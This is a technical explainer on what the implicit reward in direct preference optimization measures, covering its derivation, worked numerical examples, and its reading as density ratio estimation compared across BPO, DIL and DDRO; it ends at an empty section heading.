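# What the implicit reward in reference-anchored preference training measures

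## The implicit reward and how it is computed

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers in which someone has marked one as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to predict people's judgements, then adjust the language model until its answers score well under that reward model. DPO trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, and compares it throughout with a fixed model, usually the checkpoint from which training started. Developers of open models adopted DPO within months. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3 and Nemotron 4 340B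 among the models that used DPO or a variant of it.

The implicit reward of an answer is calculated by dividing the probability that the trained model assigns to the answer by the probability that the fixed model assigns to it, taking the logarithm, and multiplying by a constant called beta. The name comes from the claim in the DPO paper's subtitle that a language model is "secretly a reward model". Developers now often use the implicit reward as a score of how much people would like an answer. How far that use is justified depends on where the formula comes from.

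### The probability of a whole answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these figures. If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the answer has probability 0.09. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write this as

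$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer of $T$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before position $t$. Researchers borrow a word from reinforcement learning and call the model under training, seen as a probability distribution over answers, the policy ($\pi_\theta$). The fixed model is the reference model ($\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$).

An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. To avoid such small numbers, programs add the natural logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, which gives about −139 here. To score an existing answer, a program runs the prompt and answer through the model once, without sampling. This gives the probability of each answer token given the text before it, and the program adds up the logarithms.

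Both log-probabilities are sums over tokens, so their difference is too. DPO does not divide it by the length of the answer, so small differences add up. If a policy gives every token 1 per cent more probability than the reference does, the log-ratio reaches about 5 over 500 tokens. Both models must also read the same tokens. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which compares ways to score reasoning steps, inserted line breaks between steps for most of the methods but left them out for the one that uses log-ratios, because an extra delimiter would have changed the probabilities. It also applied identical formatting to the policy and the reference.

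### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for the DPO tool in the company's TRL library, gives a minimal example in which the prompt is "The sky is", the preferred answer is "blue." and the rejected answer is "green." Real pairs are longer and less clear-cut. One dataset in the original DPO experiments contains 170,000 dialogues between a person and an automated assistant. Each dialogue ends with two machine-written answers and a label showing which one a human preferred.

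The label says which answer won and nothing about by how much. To get from wins to quantities, DPO relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and Ernst Zermelo had studied in the 1920s. The Elo ratings of chess players have the same form. Each answer has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends on the gap between the two scores:

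$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The log-odds of preferring one answer to another equal the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, people choose each answer half the time. A gap of 1 means people choose the higher-reward answer 73 per cent of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88 per cent.

The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction. The model also restricts which preferences can occur. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, state the exact restriction: for any three answers A, B and C, the log-odds of preferring B to A, C to B, and A to C must sum to zero. For example, if people prefer B to A 73 per cent of the time and C to B 73 per cent of the time,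 the model requires that they prefer C to A 88 per cent of the time. If they preferred C to A only 73 per cent of the time, their ranking would still be consistent, but no set of rewards would reproduce those percentages. Wills and colleagues show that a larger network cannot fix this misfit, because it comes from the preferences themselves.

### From a reward to a policy, and back

RLHF starts from a reward and looks for the policy that earns as much of it as possible without straying far from the reference. For a given prompt, the objective is

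$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the answers that the policy generates. The second is a penalty equal to beta times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over those same answers, of the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so beta controls how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference. The penalty is useful because a learned reward is accurate only near the answers on which it was fitted, and because a policy trained without the penalty tends to collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

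This problem has an exact solution. Both terms are averages over the policy's own answers, so they combine into the average of $r-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximization into a minimization of the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-r/\beta$, which is the same as the average of

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}.$$

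The denominator is nearly a probability distribution over answers, except that it does not sum to one. Call its sum $Z(x)$ and divide by it. What remains to minimize is the KL divergence between the policy and the rescaled denominator, minus $\log Z(x)$, on which the policy has no influence. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore

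$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

It takes the reference's probability for each answer, multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, and rescales.

Rafailov and colleagues took this formula from earlier work. Their own step was to read it backwards. Taking logs and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

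The first term on the right is the implicit reward. The second, the prompt constant, is infeasible to compute because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt. But the constant is the same for every answer, so it cancels in the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model depends only on that difference.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that dropping the constant loses no information that preferences could have revealed. Two reward functions that differ by an amount depending only on the prompt predict the same choices and lead to the same optimal policy. Exactly one function in each such family is a pure log-ratio to a given reference, provided the reference gives every answer some probability. Dropping the constant does, however, remove any comparison between prompts. If the answers to one question have rewards of 0, 1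 and 2, and the answers to another have 10, 11 and 12, the implicit rewards can be identical. An answer with an implicit reward of 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than an answer with 1 on another.

### Three answers

Take a prompt with just three possible answers, and set beta to 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal policy | Log-ratio |
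|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | −0.77 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 1.23 |

The fourth column sums to 2.15, which is $Z$, and dividing each entry by $Z$ gives the optimal policy. The log-ratios are one unit apart, as the rewards are. Each log-ratio is 0.77 below its reward because log 2.15 is 0.77, and this offset is the prompt constant.

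B is the most probable answer under the optimal policy, even though C has the highest reward. The reference gave B three times the probability of C, and one extra unit of reward multiplies the odds of C against B by only 2.7. Shifting more probability to C would add more penalty than reward. A policy that always wrote C would have a reward of 2 and a penalty of 2.30, for a total of −0.30, while the unchanged reference has a total of 0.5. The optimal policy has an expected reward of 1.06 and a penalty of 0.30, for a total of 0.77. Sorting answers by implicit reward and sorting them by the policy's probability can therefore give different orders, even when the fit is perfect.

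The sign of an implicit reward shows only whether the policy gives an answer more or less probability than the reference does, with zero meaning no change. It can change even when the answer's underlying reward does not. If we halve beta to 0.5 and keep the rewards and the reference the same, the optimal policy becomes 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66, so C now leads. The implicit rewards become −1.06, −0.06 and 0.94. They are still one unit apart, but the value for B has changed sign.

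### The loss and its four log-probabilities

In practice nobody knows the rewards. DPO puts the log-ratios of the policy under training in their place in the Bradley-Terry formula, and adjusts the policy to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\big]-\beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)\big]\Big).$$

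The argument of $\sigma$ is the reward margin, the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. Computing it takes four log-probabilities, one for each answer under the policy and under the reference. The reference never changes, so its two log-probabilities can be computed once, before training begins. For the pair of C and B, the optimal policy's log-probabilities are −1.07 and −0.97, and the reference's are −2.30 and −1.20. The margin is (−1.07 + 2.30) − (−0.97 + 1.20), or 1.00.

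The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) groups the same four terms differently, as the policy's log-odds between the two answers minus the reference's. Here that is −0.10 − (−1.10) = 1.00. The policy still slightly favours B, but much less than the reference did, and the positive margin reflects that shift. Wills and colleagues point out that a positive margin does not imply that the preferred answer is now the more probable one.

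The policy usually equals the reference at the first step of training, in which case every implicit reward is zero and the loss on every pair is log 2, about 0.69. Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The more the current implicit rewards contradict the label, the larger the update's weight, and this weighting determines where training converges. Suppose 73 per cent of judges prefer C to B. Once C's implicit reward exceeds B's by 1, their labels push this margin up with weight 0.27, while the labels of the other 27 per cent push it down with weight 0.73, so the two effects cancel. Wills and colleagues show more generally that the predictor that minimizes the expected loss is the log-odds of the preference. Real runs fall short of this predictor, but DPO would attain it under an ideal fit, with unlimited data, full coverage of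 the possible answers and a model able to represent any distribution, as long as the preferences obey the Bradley-Terry model.

In the RLHF objective, beta sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes its second role, in the loss, as converting log-ratios into units of reward. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization, and 0.1 is also the default in the TRL library. At 0.1, a margin of 1 corresponds to log-ratios that differ by 10, so the odds between the two answers have changed by a factor of about 22,000, which is a modest change per token when spread over a few hundred tokens.

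Standard training tools log these quantities. Hugging Face's logged metrics include the average implicit reward of the preferred answers and of the rejected answers, the average margin between the two, and the ranking accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher implicit reward. An explicit reward model has an extra output layer that produces a score directly, without dividing by a second model's probability.

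### Where the log-ratio is in use

Several other methods keep the log-ratio but change the loss applied to it. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) places identity preference optimization (IPO), noise contrastive alignment (NCA), Cal-DPO and APO-Zero in this group. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT) and simple preference optimization (SimPO) score answers using only the policy's probabilities, so they have no implicit reward in this sense.

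Developers still train large models with DPO. *Jais 2* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred open models, describes DPO on more than 200,000 pairs and names Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 as earlier models that used it. Researchers also use the implicit reward outside the training run that produced it. *DeDPO* (2026) uses the margin to label pairs of images that no person has judged. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) applies the implicit reward of a DPO-tuned model to preference training across languages. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) used margins to select training data in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. They computed the margins with one aligned model and its earlier checkpoint, kept the 10 per cent of pairs with the smallest margins, and trained other models on those. Training on this subset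 beat training on the full dataset in more than 67.5 per cent of their comparisons.

The log-ratio is also used in training for reasoning. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) argued that a log-ratio trained only on whether final answers were right also provides scores for the intermediate steps. PRIME, described in the survey *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), uses such per-token scores in reinforcement learning while the policy is still changing. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) does something similar for agents, with the previous version of the policy as the reference. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that training on outcomes constrains only the total score for a whole answer and only loosely determines how that total is divided among the steps.

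### Three readings of one number

Suppose the implicit reward is 1.23 for answer C and 0.23 for answer B. These figures can be read as a record of human preference, in which case people choose C over B 73 per cent of the time. They can also be read as an estimate of the ratio between the probabilities that two sources of text assign to an answer. If one source writes C with probability 0.34 and the other with probability 0.10, the log of the ratio is about 1.23, whether or not anyone has compared the answers. Learning such a ratio from samples, without modelling either source separately, is called density ratio estimation. Finally, the figures can be read as a measure of how far training has moved the policy, since it has multiplied the probability of C by 3.4.

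In the three-answer example, all of these are true because the policy is the exact optimum for rewards known in advance. The formula alone guarantees much less, since it can be applied to any pair of models. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) defines the induced reward of a policy as the reward for which that policy would be optimal, and such a reward exists however the policy was produced. If we fine-tune a model on Portuguese cookery books, without preference labels, its log-ratio to the original model will give Portuguese recipes high scores. Those scores measure a real change in the model and estimate how the books differ from what the original model would have written, but they aren't based on anyone's preference between two answers.

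## What the training loss estimates

Fine-tuning a model on cookery books produces a log-ratio between two sources of text as a by-product. Statisticians usually learn such a ratio more directly, by training a classifier to distinguish samples from the two sources. DPO's loss is the same kind of classifier loss, so what its score means depends on what made the preferred and rejected answers differ.

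### Telling two sources apart

Suppose that two sources answer the same prompt with probability distributions $p$ and $q$. We collect equal numbers of answers from both, shuffle them, and train a classifier to predict where each came from. The classifier gives answer $y$ a score $s(y)$, and $\sigma(s(y))$ is its estimate of the probability that the answer came from $p$. Logistic regression looks for the scores that minimize

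$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[\log\sigma(s(y))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\log(1-\sigma(s(y)))\big].$$

A single answer contributes $-p(y)\log\sigma(s(y))-q(y)\log(1-\sigma(s(y)))$ to this sum. The derivative of that contribution with respect to the score is $q(y)\,\sigma(s(y))-p(y)\,(1-\sigma(s(y)))$, which is zero when $\sigma(s(y))=p(y)/(p(y)+q(y))$. Solving for the score gives

$$s^{*}(y)=\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

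In the earlier example with three answers, the optimal policy writes C with probability 0.343 and the reference with probability 0.1. A thousand answers from each would contain about 343 and 100 copies of C. The best estimate of the probability that a given C came from the policy is therefore 343/443, or 0.77. The log-odds of that estimate are 1.23, which equals C's log-ratio.

This procedure needs samples from the two sources but no probabilities. *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives it from Bayes' rule and allows for unequal sample sizes. If $p$ supplies twice as many answers as $q$, every score rises by log 2 and the differences between scores stay the same. The paper also advises against estimating $p$ and $q$ separately and then dividing, because the errors of the two estimates accumulate over texts as complex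 as whole answers.

### Other losses with the same target

Logistic regression is one of several ways to learn the ratio. In 2012 Masashi Sugiyama, Taiji Suzuki and Takafumi Kanamori showed that the standard methods all minimize a Bregman divergence, a measure of mismatch built from a convex function $h$. If the true ratio is $r^{*}=p/q$ and the model's ratio is $r$, the mismatch at one answer is

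$$B_h(r^{*}\,\|\,r)=h(r^{*})-h(r)-h'(r)\,(r^{*}-r).$$

This is the vertical gap at $r^{*}$ between the curve $h$ and its tangent line at $r$. If $h$ is strictly convex, the gap is zero only when $r=r^{*}$.

The loss is the average mismatch over answers from $q$. It appears to require the unknown $r^{*}$, but we can remove it. The term $h(r^{*})$ does not depend on the model, so training can ignore it. In the one other place where $r^{*}$ occurs, it multiplies $q$, and $q$ times $p/q$ is $p$. An average over $q$ thus becomes an average over $p$, which leaves

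$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[h'(r)\,r-h(r)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[h'(r)\big].$$

Both averages require only samples. Different choices of $h$ give different methods:

| Method | $h(r)$ | Loss, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | $r\log r-(1+r)\log(1+r)$ | $\mathbb{E}_q[\log(1+r)]+\mathbb{E}_p[\log(1+1/r)]$ |
| KLIEP | $r\log r-r$ | $\mathbb{E}_q[r]-\mathbb{E}_p[\log r]$ |
| LSIF | $(r-1)^2/2$ | $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_q[r^2]-\mathbb{E}_p[r]$ |

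KLIEP is short for Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure, and LSIF for least-squares importance fitting. With $r=e^{s}$, the logistic row is the classifier loss above. The same $r$ minimizes the other two losses. For LSIF, one answer contributes $\tfrac12 q r^2-p r$, whose derivative $qr-p$ is zero at $r=p/q$.

### DPO as ratio matching

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, applied this framework to preference pairs and named the result Bregman preference optimization (BPO). They begin with the policy that DPO would reach under an ideal fit. For any pair, that policy's odds between the two answers equal the reference's odds multiplied by the odds of the label, raised to the power $1/\beta$. Putting the labels on one side of this equation and the two models on the other gives a data ratio and a model ratio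 that should be equal:

$$R_{\text{data}}=\frac{P(y_l\succ y_w\mid x)}{P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)},\qquad R_\theta=\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]^{\beta}.$$

The data ratio is the odds against the label in the dataset. If 73 per cent of judges prefer C to B, a pair with C marked as preferred has a data ratio of 0.27/0.73, or 0.37. The model ratio is $e$ to the power of minus the reward margin, so a margin of 1 also gives 0.37. A policy whose model ratio matches the data ratio on every pair has the right odds between any two answers, and those odds determine the whole distribution.

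Nobody can read the data ratio off a single label, so Kim and colleagues remove it with the same substitution as before. The probability of a label times the odds against it is the probability of the opposite label, and reversing the label turns $R_\theta$ into $1/R_\theta$. The loss for one pair becomes

$$h'(R_\theta)\,R_\theta-h(R_\theta)-h'(1/R_\theta).$$

With half of the logistic $h$, the loss is $\log(1+R_\theta)$. Since $R_\theta = e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the margin, this equals $-\log\sigma(m)$, which is the DPO loss. KLIEP gives $R_\theta+\log R_\theta$, and LSIF (with $h=(R-1)^2$) gives $R_\theta^2-2/R_\theta$. Kim and colleagues prove that every strictly convex, twice differentiable $h$ leads to the same optimal policy if the model is flexible enough and every answer and every label has nonzero probability. *TokenRatio* (2026) applies the same kind of matching to single tokens.

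### How the losses treat errors

A real model cannot match the data ratio on every pair, so the choice of $h$ affects which pairs it matches well. For a single pair, the gradient of every loss in the family points in the same direction as DPO's, but its size differs between losses. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which extends BPO to data with safety labels, gives the weight on a pair as $R^2h''(R)+h''(1/R)/R$. The last three columns below show how this weight changes with the margin, scaled so that the weight at a margin of zero is 1.

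| Loss | Weight | Margin −2 | Margin 0 | Margin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | $R/(1+R)$ | 1.8 | 1 | 0.24 |
| KLIEP | $1+R$ | 4.2 | 1 | 0.57 |
| LSIF | $2R^2+2/R$ | 27 | 1 | 3.7 |
| SBA, $\lambda=-0.5$ | $\sqrt{R}/2$ | 2.7 | 1 | 0.37 |

In DPO, no pair can weigh more than twice as much as it did at the start of training, which limits the influence of a mislabelled pair. Under LSIF, a pair on which the model contradicts the label by a margin of 2 weighs 27 times as much as an undecided pair, so a few wrong labels could dominate an update. LSIF also gives more weight to pairs that already have a comfortable margin than to undecided ones. The last row is the scaled Basu's power divergence (SBA), a loss that Kim and colleagues introduced. Its setting $\lambda$ controls how the weight varies with the margin, and a scaling constant makes the first updates as large as DPO's.

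Kim and colleagues compared these losses with DPO on dialogue, using the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia and identical training settings. GPT-4 judged the trained models' answers against the preferred answers in the dataset. DPO won 48.5 per cent of the time, KLIEP 48.5, LSIF 50.5 and SBA 57.0. With 100 test prompts, the standard error is up to 5 points, so only SBA's lead is larger than the likely noise. On summarization, again with 100 examples, SBA won 61.0 per cent of the time and DPO 47.0.

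A larger test used the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own. Replacing DPO's loss with SBA raised Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate from 15.1 to 19.1 per cent. The paper's headline result, 55.9 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, is less relevant to the implicit reward because it applies SBA to the score of SimPO, which has no reference model. The fair comparison for that result is SimPO's 53.7 per cent.

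All of these tests measure the quality of the models' text, not whether the margins came closer to the true odds of the labels, which anyone using the margins as scores would need to know. The losses share an optimum in theory, but Kim and colleagues found that higher values of $\lambda$ spread the margins more widely. They also limited $R_\theta$ to at least 0.01 in the dialogue runs to keep training stable, so a pair stops contributing once its margin passes 4.6. A margin of 2 may therefore correspond to a different share of judges in a model trained with SBA than in one trained with DPO.

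Adding a term to the margin inside the loss changes the target. SafeDPO, which Nguyen and colleagues show is the logistic case of their method, adds a constant $C$ times the preferred answer's safety label minus the rejected answer's (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe). At the optimum, the reward margin plus this term equals the log-odds of the helpfulness label. When the preferred answer is safe and the rejected one is unsafe, the term is $-C$, so the reward margin is $C$ higher than it would be from the helpfulness judgements alone. The model's implicit reward is therefore helpfulness minus a penalty of $C$ for unsafe answers.

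### One sampler or two sources

BPO takes the odds of the label on each pair as given. To find out what those odds represent, we need to know how the pairs came into being. For a given prompt, let $J(a,b)$ be the probability that a pair in the dataset has $a$ as its preferred answer and $b$ as its rejected one. If $m$ is the margin of $a$ over $b$, then the margin of $b$ over $a$ is $-m$, and together the two versions of the pair contribute

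$$-J(a,b)\log\sigma(m)-J(b,a)\log(1-\sigma(m))$$

to DPO's expected loss. This has the same form as the classifier's loss for one answer, so it has the same kind of minimum:

$$m^{*}(a,b)=\log\frac{J(a,b)}{J(b,a)}.$$

The fitted margin estimates how much more often $a$ appears as preferred and $b$ as rejected than the reverse, whatever process created the pairs.

Suppose that one model with distribution $\mu$ writes both answers independently, and that a judge then prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability $\eta(a,b)$. Wills and colleagues assume this arrangement in their theory of DPO. Here $J(a,b)=2\mu(a)\mu(b)\,\eta(a,b)$. The factor $2\mu(a)\mu(b)$ is the same in $J(b,a)$ and cancels, which leaves

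$$m^{*}(a,b)=\log\frac{\eta(a,b)}{1-\eta(a,b)}=r(a)-r(b).$$

The second equality holds if the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model. The margin is then the difference in reward, and it does not depend on which answers the model that wrote them tends to produce. That tendency affects only how many labels each comparison gets.

Now suppose instead that the preferred answers come from $p$ and the rejected answers come independently from $q$. Then $J(a,b)=p(a)\,q(b)$, and

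$$m^{*}(a,b)=\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}-\log\frac{p(b)}{q(b)}.$$

The fitted score of an answer is $\log p/q$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The derivation involves no judge, so it holds whether experts picked the answers in $p$ or someone copied them from a website. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, reach this result when $q$ is the reference model. They treat DPO as contrastive predictive coding, a method that trains a score to tell a real sample from a decoy.

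The two arrangements can produce identical labels. Let $p$ be the optimal policy of the three-answer example and $q$ the reference. A pair with C preferred and B rejected then has probability 0.343 × 0.3, or 0.103, and the reverse pair has probability 0.379 × 0.1, or 0.038. C is therefore preferred in 73 per cent of the pairs that contain both B and C. A judge who assigns C one more unit of reward than B would also prefer C 73 per cent of the time.

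Checking whether the labels fit the Bradley-Terry model does not show whether anyone judged the answers. With two independent sources, the log-odds are always differences between scores, so the labels automatically satisfy the condition on triples of answers that Wills and colleagues derive. Data that nobody judged can therefore fit the model better than real human preferences do.

Some methods create such data on purpose. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) point out in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* that SPIN, which trains a model against its own outputs, has the same loss as DPO. SPIN treats demonstration answers as preferred and the current model's answers as rejected, without anyone comparing the two. Under an ideal fit, its implicit reward measures how much more typical an answer is of the demonstrations than of the model.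 If the demonstrations are better answers, the score will partly reflect quality, but it will also reflect the demonstrations' typical length, formatting and vocabulary.

A difference between sources can also reflect a judgement. Suppose one model writes all the answers, a judge approves each answer with probability $g(y)$, and a developer pairs random approved answers with random disapproved ones. The distribution of approved answers is proportional to $\mu(y)\,g(y)$, and that of disapproved answers to $\mu(y)\,(1-g(y))$. The log of their ratio is the log-odds of approval, $\log\big(g(y)/(1-g(y))\big)$, plus a constant. Statisticians call this set-up bipartite ranking, and *Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels* (2025) gives the matching classical result that the best score ranks items by their probability of a positive label.

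The margin can also be read as a preference when the answers come from two different models. If a strong and a weak model each write one answer, and a judge compares them without knowing which model wrote which, the probability that the two answers are paired is again the same in $J(a,b)$ and $J(b,a)$. It therefore cancels, and the margin is the log-odds of the judge's preference. If a developer instead marks every answer from the strong model as preferred, the margin is a difference of log-ratios between the two models. The cancellation assumes an ideal fit. With few labels per answer, a model trained on the judge's verdicts may still learn the strong model's style, because the style helps predict which answer wins.

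In the two-source result, the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,(p/q)^{1/\beta}$, because the implicit reward is beta times a log-ratio. If the rejected answers come from the reference and beta is 1, the policy equals $p$, the source of the preferred answers. With a smaller beta, the policy exaggerates the differences between $p$ and the reference. In the example, C has a probability of about a third under $p$, but more than 99.9 per cent under the optimal policy at the common beta setting of 0.1.

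### Three ratios compared

Several papers describe preference training as density ratio estimation, but they mean different ratios. BPO estimates the odds of a label on a pair. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues propose a method called direct imitation learning (DIL), which estimates the ratio of preferred answers to the reference. Their aim is to make the policy imitate the distribution of preferred answers, $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$, by minimizing the KL divergence from the policy to that distribution. Adding and subtracting $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ turns this aim into the RLHF objective with beta equal to 1 and a reward of $\log(\pi_{\text{chosen}}/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The optimal policy is then $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$, and the prompt constant is zero. With LSIF as the estimator, the loss for one pair is

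$$\frac12\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)^{2}-\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}.$$

The squared term in LSIF requires samples from the reference, but DIL uses the rejected answers instead. *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (2026), which builds on DIL, explicitly assumes that the rejected answers follow the reference distribution. This cannot be exactly true if a judge chose between two samples from the reference, because the rejected answer is worse than a typical sample. In that case, the loss pulls the model towards the ratio of preferred to rejected answers. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues considered using both answers in each pair, which would have reproduced the reference distribution in this case. They used only the rejected answers because they wanted to make those answers less probable, and they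 report that this works well in practice. On the dialogue dataset that Kim and colleagues used, GPT-4 preferred DIL's answers to the dataset's preferred ones 65.0 per cent of the time, against 59.4 per cent for DPO.

Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, estimate the ratio of non-preferred to preferred answers, $p^{-}/p^{+}$. Their method, DDRO, needs two collections of answers but no pairing between them. It assumes that the reference is a fixed mixture of the two distributions:

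$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}=t\,p^{+}+(1-t)\,p^{-}.$$

This would hold if the reference wrote all the answers and a person then approved the same share $t$ of them on every prompt, hard or easy. Dividing the equation by $p^{+}$ gives $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/p^{+}=t+(1-t)\,p^{-}/p^{+}$, so DDRO's ratio determines DIL's. DDRO replaces $p^{+}$ with the policy and fits the result by logistic regression.

Higuchi and Suzuki prove that DDRO is statistically consistent. If the model can represent $p^{+}$, the policy converges to it as the data grow, with a squared error that falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the size of the smaller collection. Unlike DPO's guarantee, the proof requires no Bradley-Terry model or other account of how people choose, because DDRO has a different target. Takahashi and colleagues, who adopt the phrase "true human preference" for $p^{+}$, explain that it means only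 the distribution of answers that an annotator marked as preferred. They add that the guarantee does not cover the version of DDRO used in practice, because that version alters the loss to prevent unstable training.

| Method | Ratio that it estimates | Policy under an ideal fit | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPO, including DPO | Odds of the label on a pair | Reference × exp(reward/beta), rescaled | Label log-odds are differences between scores |
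| DIL | Preferred answers to reference | Distribution of preferred answers | Rejected answers are typical of the reference |
| DDRO | Non-preferred to preferred answers | Distribution of preferred answers | Reference is a fixed mixture of both |

The three-answer example shows how much the targets differ. The reference generates both answers in each pair, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the three answers, and a Bradley-Terry judge labels the pairs using rewards of 0, 1 and 2, respectively. The three middle columns give log-ratios relative to answer A, with DDRO's ratio inverted so that higher means better.

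| Answer | Label odds | Preferred to non-preferred | Preferred to reference | Share of preferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| C | 2.00 | 1.81 | 0.71 | 0.16 |

All the ratios rank the answers correctly, but only the label odds recover the rewards. Separating the pairs into two collections shrinks the gaps between answers slightly, because it discards which answer lost to which. Kim and colleagues make the same criticism of DDRO. Dividing by the reference shrinks the gaps much more, because even an answer that wins every comparison can be at most twice as common among the preferred answers as in the reference.

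The last column shows the policy that DDRO converges to and DIL is designed to reach. It produces A, the worst answer, 47 per cent of the time, because many pairs contain two copies of A and one of them has to be preferred. DPO's optimal policy for the same labels produces A 28 per cent of the time at a beta of 1 and almost never at 0.1. A method can therefore be consistent in Higuchi and Suzuki's sense and still lead to a policy only modestly better than the reference.

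Experiments have not shown that either target gives better models. Higuchi and Suzuki split a paired dataset into two collections and found that DDRO roughly matched or slightly beat DPO on five benchmarks, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. The answers came with the dataset, so there was no particular reason to expect the mixture assumption to hold for the models they trained. In Takahashi and colleagues' tests on AlpacaEval, DPO did better with two Qwen 2.5 models (12.4 per cent against 8.5 per cent for the larger), and DDRO did better with two Llama 3 models (17.3 per cent against 16.0 per cent for the larger).

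If the rejected answers are independent samples from the reference and beta is 1, DPO and DIL have the same optimal policy. DDRO's assumption fails in that case unless $t$ is close to zero, because mixing the preferred answers into the reference changes the distribution whenever the two differ. If both answers are instead sampled from the reference and a judge compares them, DDRO's assumption holds exactly with $t = 1/2$. DPO then recovers the judge's rewards, but DIL's assumption about the rejected answers is wrong.

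## Deciding what the preference labels express

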